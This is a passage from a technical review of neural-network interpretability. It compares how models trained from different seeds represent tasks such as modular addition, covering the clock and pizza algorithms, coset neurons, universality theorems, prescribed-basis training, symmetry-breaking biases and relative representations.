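The objection to the Markov result still applies. Both models need to represent the names, which one repeats, and the answer at the final token. If they encode these variables linearly, fitted maps between the cores will translate one model's encoding into the other's, and A will transfer even if the two models use different attention heads to move the information. We could measure this effect by treating a hand-written list of the names and their roles as a seventh "model". If an operator carried from that list predicts the swaps as well as one carried from a real model, the transfer shows only that the models represent the same task variables.

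Schiffman also compared the single-site cores between models after removing the effects of the task variables and the sentence template. The three leading canonical correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled. The cores therefore share some content beyond the labels, although it could still come from other properties of the prompts.

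In another intervention, Schiffman tried to reverse the models' answer by adding two vectors to the core state at the repeated name. One was an average shift between sentences in which different names repeat, and the other was the difference between the two names' own representations. Adding both reversed the answer in all six models, with AUC below 0.03, but neither did so reliably alone. The models thus respond to the same combination of a repetition signal and a name, which a correlation between their cores could not have shown. The experiment does not identify which heads read this combination or how they turn it into an answer.

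## Deciding whether two runs use the same algorithm

Two models can represent the same decision along matching axes but compute it through different steps. Such differences are easier to detect in a task whose possible methods we know in detail, and the best-understood example is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n. On a clock face, where n = 12, 10 + 5 gives 3.

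### Addition on a circle

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small trained transformer added numbers modulo 113. The network turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and chose the output whose angle matched the sum. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) breaks this algorithm into three steps. The steps use w = 2πk/n, where n is the modulus and the whole number k is the frequency.

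1. Represent a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b by (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Compute the point for the sum, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible output c the logit cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc, which equals cos w(a + b − c).

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

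On the clock face with k = 1, each number is 30 degrees past the previous one. So 10 lies at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 5 lies at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). Step 2 gives (0, 1), which is the position of 3, at 90 degrees. The correct answer, 3, gets a logit of 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 each get 0.87, so a little noise could change the output.

With k = 5, each number lies 150 degrees past the previous one. This puts 10 at 60 degrees and 5 at 30 degrees, and their sum is again 90 degrees, where 3 also lies at this frequency. The neighbouring outputs 2 and 4 now get logits of −0.87. If the network adds the logits from both circles, output 3 gets a logit of 2 and no other output gets more than 1. The second frequency raises the margin from 0.13 to 1, which is a good reason for a network to use several frequencies.

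### Planes and frequencies

Each circle lies in a plane of the network's activation space. In another run, the same circle may lie in a different plane, start at a different angle, or run in the opposite direction. A rotation or reflection undoes these differences, so in the residual stream they are only changes of coordinates.

A difference in frequency is not a change of coordinates. Suppose run A uses only k = 1 and run B uses only k = 5. Across the 12 numbers, neither coordinate of A's circle correlates with either coordinate of B's. The best affine map from A to B therefore has an explained variance of 0, the Procrustes fit has an explained variance of −1, and the canonical correlations and CKA are all 0. Under every alignment method in Section 3, the runs would appear to have nothing in common, although both carry out the same three steps.

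The eigenvalues also differ, because adding 1 to an input rotates A's circle by 30 degrees and B's by 150. The runs share a more abstract property. If M is the matrix that adds 1, then M¹² is the identity in both.

Instead, a symmetry of the task relates the two circles. Multiplying every number by 5 preserves addition, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). Run B's point for a is run A's point for 5a, so the circles match if we pair a in run B with 5a in run A. When n is prime, such a relabelling connects any two frequencies, and nothing in the task favours one over the other. But if each run has several frequencies, each circle may need its own relabelling, and then no single pairing of the inputs aligns the whole networks.

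### How the choice varies between seeds

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the algorithm from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the permutations of five items. The network represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and uses the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ as the logit for c. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when c is the correct answer. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation through the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos w(a + b − c), twice the logit in step 3.

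Every finite group has a limited set of irreducible representations, which are basic ways of assigning a matrix to each of its elements. They have the same role here as frequencies do in modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. On average across seeds, a few representations explained at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights for every group.

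The representations a network learned depended on the seed. In 50 runs on the permutations of five items, networks most often used two of the six non-trivial representations, but some used more. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that weak universality holds here but strong universality does not.

Variance was a poor guide to which parts of the neurons' activity these networks relied on. The part that depends on the combined element ab made up only 8% to 17% of the variance. In one network trained on permutations, removing that part for the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depend on a or b alone made no difference to the loss.

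Schiffman found a similar pattern in three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53. Their test accuracy stayed near chance until about epoch 800 and then jumped, a delayed generalisation called grokking. At each checkpoint, Schiffman used ACE to extract a core and fitted a matrix for the effect of adding 1. The eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle until the jump, when they moved onto it, as expected if the network had learned rotations. All three networks learned rotations, but at different frequencies.

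The cores then kept growing, from about 15 dimensions to about 50 over 20,000 epochs with weight decay, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions to bring accuracy down to chance. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

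Schiffman's explanation is that spreading the computation over many frequencies needs smaller weights. Let αₖ be the strength of frequency k in the logits, and suppose that the squared size of the weights is proportional to Σ αₖ². Schiffman minimises this sum while keeping a margin δ over the adjacent wrong answer. We can instead require the margin over every wrong answer. With 26 frequencies of equal strength α, the right answer leads every other by 26.5α, so the sum is 26(δ/26.5)², or 0.037δ². With a single frequency, the right answer leads the closest wrong one by only 0.007α, so α must be about 142δ and the sum is about 20,000δ². The real incentive to use many frequencies is probably weaker, because each αₖ is a product of weights from several layers, and the squared size of those weights grows more slowly than αₖ².

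This growth makes seeds harder to compare in two ways. Two runs that each use 25 of the 26 frequencies must share at least 24, so a difference obvious at grokking could nearly vanish with longer training. The eigenvalues also become less informative because, as in the Markov experiment, an arbitrary encoding can reproduce them. If 53 arbitrary vectors for the answers spanned 52 dimensions around their mean, the fitted matrix would have exactly the 26 pairs of eigenvalues that the Fourier algorithm predicts, whereas in 15 dimensions arbitrary vectors would fit badly. The compact core at grokking is therefore better evidence for the algorithm than the nearly full one at the end of training.

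### The clock and the pizza

Step 2 multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. To see what happens without input-dependent weights, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with standard attention and one with constant attention weights. The standard transformer learned roughly the algorithm above, which they call the clock, while the other learned a procedure they call the pizza.

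The pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double that angle. It can do so approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is

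|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

For 10 + 5 on the clock face with k = 1, the average is (−0.18, −0.18), which lies at 225 degrees. Doubling that angle and subtracting 360 degrees gives 90 degrees, the position of 3. But the final vector is (0, 0.26), where the clock algorithm would produce (0, 1), so the pizza algorithm points to the right answer more weakly. For 10 + 4, the two points are opposite each other, so their average is zero and this circle can't give an answer. With an odd n such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, and pairs nearly opposite at one frequency may be closer together at another.

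We can test for these differences without aligning any runs. The pizza algorithm's logit for the right answer depends on a − b, unlike the clock's. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

Gradients provide another test. The pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to a's embedding has the same effect as the same change to b's, and the cosine between the output's gradients with respect to the two embeddings should be 1. In a pure clock, the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages about zero over random pairs. The average was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the standard one, so even the standard network seems to have relied partly on the sum.

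The comparison so far is between architectures, not between seeds. Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between constant and standard. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock procedure and those with wider layers the pizza procedure, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Some networks may use one procedure at some frequencies and the other at the rest. Because the sweep varied the settings along with the initial weights, it doesn't show how often two seeds with identical settings would learn different procedures.

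The choice between clock and pizza also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, had embeddings that passed the test for circles. Others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future work. Some ordinary circles may also have failed, because the test checks whether each of the first four principal components is a wave with a single frequency. If two frequencies have equal variance, principal component analysis can return any mixture of them, and an even mixture scores 0.5, far below the cut-off of 0.995.

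### A competing account based on cosets

Researchers have disagreed about what networks of the same design do with permutations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated Chughtai and colleagues' set-up for permutations of five and six items, but found neurons that test for membership of cosets. A coset is the set we get by combining one fixed element with every member of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. In addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The permutations that move item 1 to position 5 also form a coset.

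Suppose we apply a permutation τ and then a permutation σ. Together they move item 1 to position 5 exactly when τ moves item 1 to the position that σ sends to position 5. A neuron can check this by assigning the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five positions. It takes the number for the position where τ puts item 1 and subtracts the number for the position that σ sends to position 5. The result is zero only if the two positions match. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, but a second neuron with the opposite signs recovers them. There are 25 such checks, one for each item and position, and their results identify the combined permutation.

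Some of the same evidence supports both accounts. For each item and position, we can define a function that equals 1 when a permutation moves that item to that position, and 0 otherwise. The permutations where the function equals 1 form a coset. After we subtract their means, these 25 functions span a 16-dimensional space, which is the same space spanned by the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' most important representation. A network built from these cosets would therefore pass the test of how much variance in the embeddings the representation explains, even if it never multiplied matrices.

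Counting the values each neuron takes is a better test. A mixture of matrix entries can take up to 120 different values, one for each permutation of five items, while the coset neuron above needs only five. Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to almost every neuron took a few discrete values that corresponded to the cosets of some subgroup. This favours their account of the neurons, though the trace formula could still describe the logits correctly.

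Exact cosets can't explain the modular addition networks, though, because n is prime in each (53, 59 or 113). The only subgroups are therefore {0} and the whole group, so there are no useful cosets to test for.

### One template for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to bring the clock, the pizza and the coset account under one description. Their model of a neuron has the input

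cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n) + cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n),

where f is its frequency and s_A and s_B set which numbers excite it most. They compare neurons of different frequencies by relabelling the numbers. For example, when f = 17 and n = 59, the right relabelling uses steps of 7, because 17 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The numbers 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on then lie next to each other on the neuron's circle.

They call a run of neighbours on this relabelled circle an approximate coset. If f divides n, a neuron can respond identically to every number in an exact coset. Otherwise, its response fades from one neighbour to the next. The proposed algorithm uses a few frequencies and, for each frequency, neurons that fire on different approximate cosets containing the right answer. The right answer is the only number in all of these cosets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number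 from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. With m frequencies drawn at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine are enough for n = 5,900. Networks trained with many different values of n showed similarly slow growth. The 26 frequencies in Schiffman's longest runs are harder to reconcile with the theorem, but it gives the number of frequencies a network needs, not the number it will have after thousands more epochs of weight decay.

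McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and many networks kept perfect accuracy across a wide range of settings. In deeper transformers, later layers also needed terms in a + b. Sums of separate waves in a and b fitted the first layer well even in networks with standard attention, which agrees with the 0.33 gradient score above.

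If the first-layer neurons are waves, they must fire on approximate cosets, because a cosine is positive along an unbroken arc of its circle and any such arc is an approximate coset by definition. The claim about approximate cosets therefore adds less than it seems to. The better evidence for a link with exact cosets is that networks trained with n = 66 tended to learn frequencies that produce them. The extension to groups other than modular addition is still a conjecture, which McCracken and colleagues base partly on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations.

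### The answer depends on the level of description

McCracken and colleagues' template describes the networks at a level that leaves out the differences in logits and gradients between clock and pizza. Those differences still exist, so the template doesn't refute the distinction. The table shows how three differences between runs appear at five levels of description.

| Level of description | Same circles, different planes | Different frequencies | Clock and pizza with the same frequencies |
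|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same | Same |
| Waves whose combined logits favour a + b | Same | Same | Same |
| How the network combines a and b | Same | Same | Different |
| Which frequencies it uses | Same | Different | Same |
| Raw directions | Different | Different | Different |

The levels can't all be ordered from loose to strict. Two clocks with different frequencies combine the inputs in the same way, while a clock and a pizza can use the same frequencies but combine the inputs differently. Whether two runs use "the same algorithm" therefore has no answer until we choose a level.

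We should choose the level of description before comparing the runs, since otherwise we could pick whichever level gives the answer we expected. Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of level as a hypothesis, to be tested against evidence from adjacent levels. In modular addition, for instance, the claim that all runs rotate their inputs predicts how the logits should change with a + b − c, which we can check without specifying any frequency. The claim that all runs use a clock also predicts that the correct answer's logit won't depend on a − b, but in the pizza networks it does.

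### Several explanations of one network

Even with the level fixed, a network may not have a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of the same task. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to check every possible circuit.

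They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that connect inputs to outputs, that could do the task alone, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in those circuits as logic gates, requiring the gates' values to follow from the neurons' activations at every step. They found 25 different explanations that fitted exactly.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms. One computes (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), and the other computes (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). To test an algorithm, they replaced an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network with its value from a different input, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network's neurons in 159 ways.

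These results assume that the explanations compete, meaning that they have the same goal and the same kind of parts. They also come from a very small task. XOR has four basic input pairs, while addition modulo 59 has 3,481 pairs and over 200,000 logits, so competing explanations have many more chances to fail. The clock formula failed on the constant-attention network, where the pizza formula fitted much better. The dispute over permutations suggests that larger tasks can still have the same problem, since explained variance supports both the matrix and coset explanations.

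Comparisons across seeds need a baseline like the one for SAE seeds. Suppose we explain run A with the clock algorithm and run B with the pizza algorithm. Before we attribute the difference to the model seed, we should test both explanations on both runs. If both explanations pass on both runs, we have two explanations but no evidence that the runs differ.

### Comparing runs without naming the algorithm

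Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this difficulty by asking whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this equivalence based on the similarity of the models' representations, and an algorithm for estimating it.

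Modular addition shows why a single similarity score wouldn't be enough to decide whether two runs use the same algorithm. Suppose every run uses the clock algorithm with five equally strong frequencies, chosen at random from the 29 available modulo 59. Two runs would share 0.86 frequencies on average, and the CKA between their embeddings would average only 0.17, so a low score is normal for two runs of the same algorithm. To interpret a score, we'd need to know how much scores vary among many implementations of that algorithm, so it makes sense to emphasize all implementations.

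The principle lets us leave the algorithm unnamed, but we still have to decide which differences between networks to ignore, and so which networks count as implementations. If the interpretation is "a clock at frequency 17", a clock at frequency 3 doesn't implement it. If the interpretation is "a clock", clocks at both frequencies do.

### Do hard tasks force runs to agree?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make the opposite case to Méloux and colleagues in *Contravariance Theory*. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard task should resemble each other, and they prove two kinds of theorem that make this precise.

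If an affine map connects the two networks at two neighbouring layers, measured just before the nonlinearity, then by the theorem their neurons must match one by one, apart from scaling. ReLU bends a neuron's response where its input crosses zero. If run B's neurons were mixtures of run A's, its bends would be in different places, and no affine map at the next layer could move or remove them. The theorem covers only neurons whose bends affect the task. The share of matched neurons is at least m/d, where d is the width of the layer and m is the fewest such neurons with which a network of that design could do the task equally well.

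The other kind of theorem starts from the two networks' final outputs. If an affine map connects those outputs and neither network has redundant neurons, the earlier layers must match too, except on a set of weights of measure zero. Yamins and Nayebi cite image classifiers trained from different seeds, whose activations were nearly linear maps of each other before each nonlinearity and less similar after it.

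The theorem requires an affine map between the two runs' logits, but in modular addition, two runs with different frequencies can both be 100% accurate without one. A clock and a pizza also lack such a map, because the pizza's logits depend on a − b. These networks don't contradict the theorem, but they show that it may not apply even when both runs solve the task perfectly. Very long training might make it apply. If all 26 frequencies modulo 53 became equally strong, every run would give the right answer a logit of 26 and every other answer −0.5, up to a common scale.

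Even when two networks behave almost identically, their neurons might not match. Suppose a clock network has separate embeddings for a and b, and we reorder them so that it treats a as a + 1 and b as b − 1. The sum is unchanged, so the logits should be almost unchanged too. But at frequency 17 modulo 59, each neuron's preferred values of a and b have moved 104 degrees around its circle. The exact theorem doesn't rule this out, because the logits agree only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi have a version for approximate agreement, but it depends on constants that they haven't calculated, and this example suggests that the agreement would have to be very close.

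Modular addition may also be too easy for the theory to constrain its solutions much. If 40 of a layer's 512 neurons could do the task as well as the whole layer, the first theorem would guarantee a match for only 8% of the layer's neurons. We should then expect a variety of solutions, and a language model's much harder task might leave less room for variety. But nobody has measured m for a language model. The theory also assumes that trained networks have little redundancy and that training doesn't steer them towards the exceptional cases, and Yamins and Nayebi themselves regard both assumptions as open. Schiffman's growing cores are a clear example of redundancy that training creates.

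In transformers, the theory predicts that two runs will have matching MLP neurons and matching attention heads, up to the free changes of coordinates within each head. In the residual stream, it predicts only that some affine map connects the runs. This fits the symmetries in Section 2, so unmatched residual coordinates don't count against the theory. To test it on two runs that add modulo 59, we should match the MLP neurons directly, but fit an affine map before comparing the circles in the residual stream.

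## Choosing the coordinate frame in advance

Fitted maps add errors of their own, and comparing ten runs with one another means aligning 45 pairs. Instead, we can give every run the same coordinate frame by penalising each network during training for using other axes, building fixed axes into its architecture, or converting it to a standard form after training.

### Training a network into a prescribed basis

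Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 small to use a residual-stream basis chosen before training. Let the columns of an orthogonal matrix B be the chosen axes, and let u = Bᵀx be the coordinates of a layer's normalised input x along them. Write Mᵢⱼ for the average of uᵢuⱼ over tokens. Oskin added this penalty to the training loss at each of the first six layers:

Σ Mᵢⱼ² / (MᵢᵢMⱼⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

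The penalty is zero when no two coordinates are correlated. Dividing each term by its own two diagonal entries is essential. If the penalty were instead the sum of all off-diagonal Mᵢⱼ² divided by the sum of all Mᵢⱼ², including the diagonal, the network could lower it by enlarging one coordinate without reducing any correlation. Suppose three coordinates have average squares of 1, 1 and v, and the only nonzero off-diagonal entry is M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 0.5. This simpler penalty is 0.5/(2.5 + v²), which falls from 0.14 to 0.005 as v rises from 1 to 10, while Oskin's penalty is 0.5 for every v.

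Oskin also applied the penalty to each layer separately, because a network can satisfy a pooled penalty by aligning only the easiest layers. B was random because activations that are uncorrelated along the standard axes stay uncorrelated when those axes are reordered, so using the standard axes and comparing them with a reordered basis would show no difference.

During training, a second penalty kept the first six layers' activations perpendicular to the read-out directions and aligned the last six layers' activations with them. A fixed random rotation between the two halves also turned the residual stream by 90 degrees.

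Seven of eight seeds produced usable models. In those models, the off-diagonal energy was 3 to 28 times lower in the prescribed basis than in comparison bases, and the gap appeared at all six layers. When Oskin removed the five largest principal directions, the prescribed basis was still better by a factor of four, so one inflated direction can't explain the result. The alignment was weaker in the raw residual stream, before normalisation, and there it was strongest in the first three layers.

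Perplexity, a measure of next-token error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5, and accuracy on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of ordinary models. Models with the other two constraints but no prescribed basis had a perplexity of 19.3, so the basis may account for only about half the increase. These models succeeded in seven of eight seeds, compared with two of eight without the boundary rotation and five of nine under ordinary training. The high success rate therefore probably comes from the rotation, not the basis.

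The boundary rotation R doesn't fix the frame by itself, because if we rotate the early layers by S, we can compensate by rotating the later ones by RSR⁻¹. Oskin's models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, which requires S = RSR⁻¹. R is a quarter turn in each of 384 planes, so this condition still allows 384² = 147,456 of the 294,528 dimensions of rotation, ignoring the limits that normalisation adds.

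### What a prescribed basis leaves free

Even with the penalty at zero, the axes can appear in any order and with either sign. Comparing two runs that share B would still require matching their axes one-to-one, though that is a much smaller problem than finding a rotation.

The penalty also doesn't determine which concept lies on which axis, or whether a concept lies on an axis. In the toy network from the first section, plurality x₁ and past tense x₂ are independent, so the coordinates (x₁, x₂) are uncorrelated. But (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 are uncorrelated too, and each mixes the two concepts equally. A network could satisfy the penalty with either pair.

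Oskin drew a new basis for each run and measured how well that run adopted it, but doesn't report comparing two runs that share a basis. Oskin predicts that such runs would be "directly comparable" without an alignment step, but comparing them would at least require matching their axes.

The missing experiment is to train models from several seeds with the same B, find the best reordering and sign flips of the axes at one layer, and score that map on new text. If the map did nearly as well as a Procrustes rotation, the shared basis would have removed most of the ambiguity. We could then check whether the same reordering works at the other five layers.

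### Adding fixed biases to attention heads

We can also change the architecture so that rotated networks no longer compute the same function. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, did this by adding biases to each head's queries and values that training never updates. With a query bias b, the attention score becomes

(q + b)ᵀk = qᵀk + bᵀk.

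Rotating the queries and keys by R leaves qᵀk unchanged but turns the bias term bᵀk into bᵀRk. The score stays the same for every key only if R leaves b unchanged. One bias therefore removes only 63 of the 2,016 dimensions of rotation in a 64-dimensional head. To remove the rest, Silverstein and colleagues drew new biases for every training batch and used the mean bias at test time.

Whether random biases favour a particular frame depends on their distribution. The query biases had a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate and a standard deviation that rose from 0.05 to 0.15 across the 64 coordinates. No rotation preserves that distribution, so every seed trains with the same preferred axes. The value biases had the same standard deviation in every coordinate and, in some runs, a mean of zero. In those runs, rotating the biases doesn't change their distribution, so the argument in Section 2 still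 applies, and plain gradient descent would leave each run's value coordinates randomly rotated.

Silverstein and colleagues mainly wanted to improve training. They trained GPT-2-size models on 500 million tokens with four optimisers and reported the better of two seeds. The biases lowered the validation loss from 3.93 to 3.35 with Energy Conserving Descent (a physics-based optimiser), from 3.84 to 3.67 with momentum gradient descent, and from 3.49 to 3.33 with SOAP. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. They point out that AdamW is the only one of the four that doesn't even approximately respect rotations. The gain also depended on the feed-forward activation function. With Energy Conserving Descent, it averaged 0.49 for a function with learnable slopes and 0.03 for GELU.

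The query bias also gave some features a fixed location. A token whose key points along the mean bias gets more attention from every query. In one head, the cosine between key and bias was 0.94 for "Considering" and "Given", and −0.88 for the word fragment "oll". In all 12 models that Silverstein and colleagues analysed, words that start sentences were more common among the best-aligned tokens than among the worst-aligned. Those models came from only four seeds, so they aren't 12 independent tests. The heads in a layer can still swap places, because their biases all have the same distribution.

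### Sharing frozen weights between runs

Another way to break symmetries is to freeze some weights at values that every run shares. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, froze a different random set of incoming weights for each neuron. If neuron 1 has its third weight frozen and neuron 2 has its fifth frozen, we can't swap the neurons without moving trained values into frozen positions. Lim and colleagues prove that freezing weights this way removes the permutation symmetries when the frozen weights are zero, but in practice they used random values much larger than typical trained weights.

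They tested the method by averaging the weights of two runs with the same frozen entries. The table gives the barrier, which is the loss of the averaged network minus the mean loss of the original two. Git Re-Basin is the reordering method of Ainsworth and colleagues.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Reordered with Git Re-Basin | Shared frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST digits | 0.188 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
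| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

Freezing weights lowered the barrier more than reordering did, without any alignment afterwards. However, the trained weights of two such runs were often about as far apart as those of ordinary runs, so a low barrier doesn't show that neuron 17 does the same job in both. Correlating each neuron's activations with those of the same-numbered neuron in the other run would test this. Lim and colleagues didn't explore interpretability in depth, and report that these networks can take longer to train. A second method, which replaced the activation function with one that mixes neurons through a fixed random matrix, lowered the barrier less.

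In a transformer, the obvious weights to share across seeds are the input embeddings and the output matrix. If the embeddings are frozen, a rotation of the residual stream would have to leave each of them unchanged. Only the identity does this if the embeddings span the whole stream. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) shows that freezing embeddings is practical, because transformers learned language with frozen embeddings based only on the visual shapes of characters.

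Some frozen embeddings fix very little of the coordinate frame, though. *Growing Transformers* (2025) tested one that writes each token's ID number as 16 binary digits and repeats them to fill the residual stream. These embeddings span at most 16 dimensions, so in a 768-dimensional stream with a trainable output matrix, they would leave 282,376 of the 294,528 dimensions of rotation free.

Even when the frozen ends rule out every exact rotation, the layers between them can still pass information along different directions in each run, as they did in McCann's bracket models with shared ends.

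Work on image classifiers has developed the idea of frozen outputs further. *CoReS* (2021) fixes the output weights at the corners of a regular shape, so training can only move each class's features towards its assigned corner. With three classes in a plane, the corners would be 120 degrees apart in every run. *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets an image-search system switch to an updated model without reprocessing its stored images. The usual loss aligns only the average features, so the paper adds a second loss term to capture more of the structure.

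This design would be hard to copy in a language model. A simplex, whose corners are all equally far apart, needs 50,256 dimensions to give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens its own corner.

### Converting a finished network to a standard form

Training-time methods don't help with a model that someone else has already trained, but we can choose its coordinates by a rule that gives the same result for every equivalent network.

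Whitening, the first step of CCA, is one such rule. Cain describes it as a choice that fixes the metric, because it removes any stretch. But whitened activations stay white after any rotation, so whitening alone doesn't choose axes.

If a residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary only up to a rotation, we can use its principal axes, ordered by variance, as the frame. If all the variances differ, this determines the frame except for the sign of each axis. SliceGPT, a compression method that Oskin discusses, rotates the stream to its principal axes to choose which dimensions to delete.

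An attention head can be put in a standard form without any data. As *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out, changing the basis of a head's values doesn't change the product W_O W_V. We can therefore take the singular value decomposition of this product, W_O W_V = USVᵀ, and use √S·Vᵀ as the new value matrix and U√S as the new output matrix. Equivalent networks then have the same value coordinates up to sign, provided the nonzero singular values are distinct. This holds even if their residual streams are rotated, because a rotation R turns V into RV and x into Rx, and (RV)ᵀRx = Vᵀx. If several query heads share one value head, we can stack their output matrices first and decompose the combined product.

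*SVD-Attention* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the matrix that determines a head's query-key scores, which gives one basis for queries and another for keys. In models with RoPE, no single matrix determines the scores at every distance, so the standard form of this method doesn't apply to them.

### Nearly equal singular values

Standard forms become unstable when two singular values or variances are close. Suppose one run has the covariance matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and a second run differs only by an off-diagonal entry of 0.01. For a gap g between the variances and an off-diagonal entry e, the principal axes turn by

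θ = ½ arctan(2e/g),

which is 0.6 degrees here. If the variances are 1.01 and 1 instead, the same change turns the axes by 32 degrees. If they are exactly equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane is equally valid and the rule doesn't choose between them.

Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so many variances are likely to be close. Suppose the k-th largest variance is proportional to 1/k, and we estimate the covariance from n independent Gaussian activations. Sampling error would typically turn the k-th axis towards the next one by about ½ arctan(2k/√n). With 65,000 activations, that is 2 degrees for the tenth axis and 19 degrees for the hundredth, even if the two runs are identical up to rotation. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error would probably be larger.

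We can avoid much of this problem by grouping directions with similar variances into one subspace, which stays stable even when the axes inside it rotate. Oskin's prescribed basis is also unstable when coordinates have similar average squares. If two uncorrelated coordinates have average squares of 1.01 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees creates a correlation of only 0.005, which barely changes the penalty.

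### Coordinates from anchor inputs

We can avoid choosing axes by describing each activation through its similarity to a fixed set of inputs. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced this method. We choose anchor inputs a₁, …, a_m, pass them through each network, and replace the activation h(x) with

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_m))).

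Suppose that in one run, two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another input has activation (0, 1). That input's relative coordinates are (0, 0.71). A quarter turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and the input's activation to (−1, 0), but leaves the relative coordinates unchanged. Stretching the second axis of the original activations by a factor of 3 changes the relative coordinates to (0, 0.95).

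*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that relative coordinates allowed models trained from different seeds, or with different architectures, to be stitched together without fitting a map between them. The number of coordinates depends only on the number of anchors, so the models can also have different widths. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses relative coordinates to move monitoring probes between language models. One version joins the activations from all layers before computing the similarities, so the models can differ in depth too.

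We could use the same idea to match feature directions between runs. The cosines between an SAE decoder direction φ and the anchor activations don't change when we rotate the run's activation space, so we could match features by comparing their lists of cosines. We should subtract the mean activation from the anchors first, since a large shared component would make all the lists look alike.

Poorly chosen anchors lose information. With 300 anchors in a 512-dimensional space, at least 212 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them and affect the cosines only through the activation's length. Adding near-copies of existing anchors doesn't help. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) addresses this by learning the anchors. It also replaces the ordinary inner product with the whitened product uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations.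 This product stays the same under any invertible linear map, but like CCA, it can give noisy directions too much weight.

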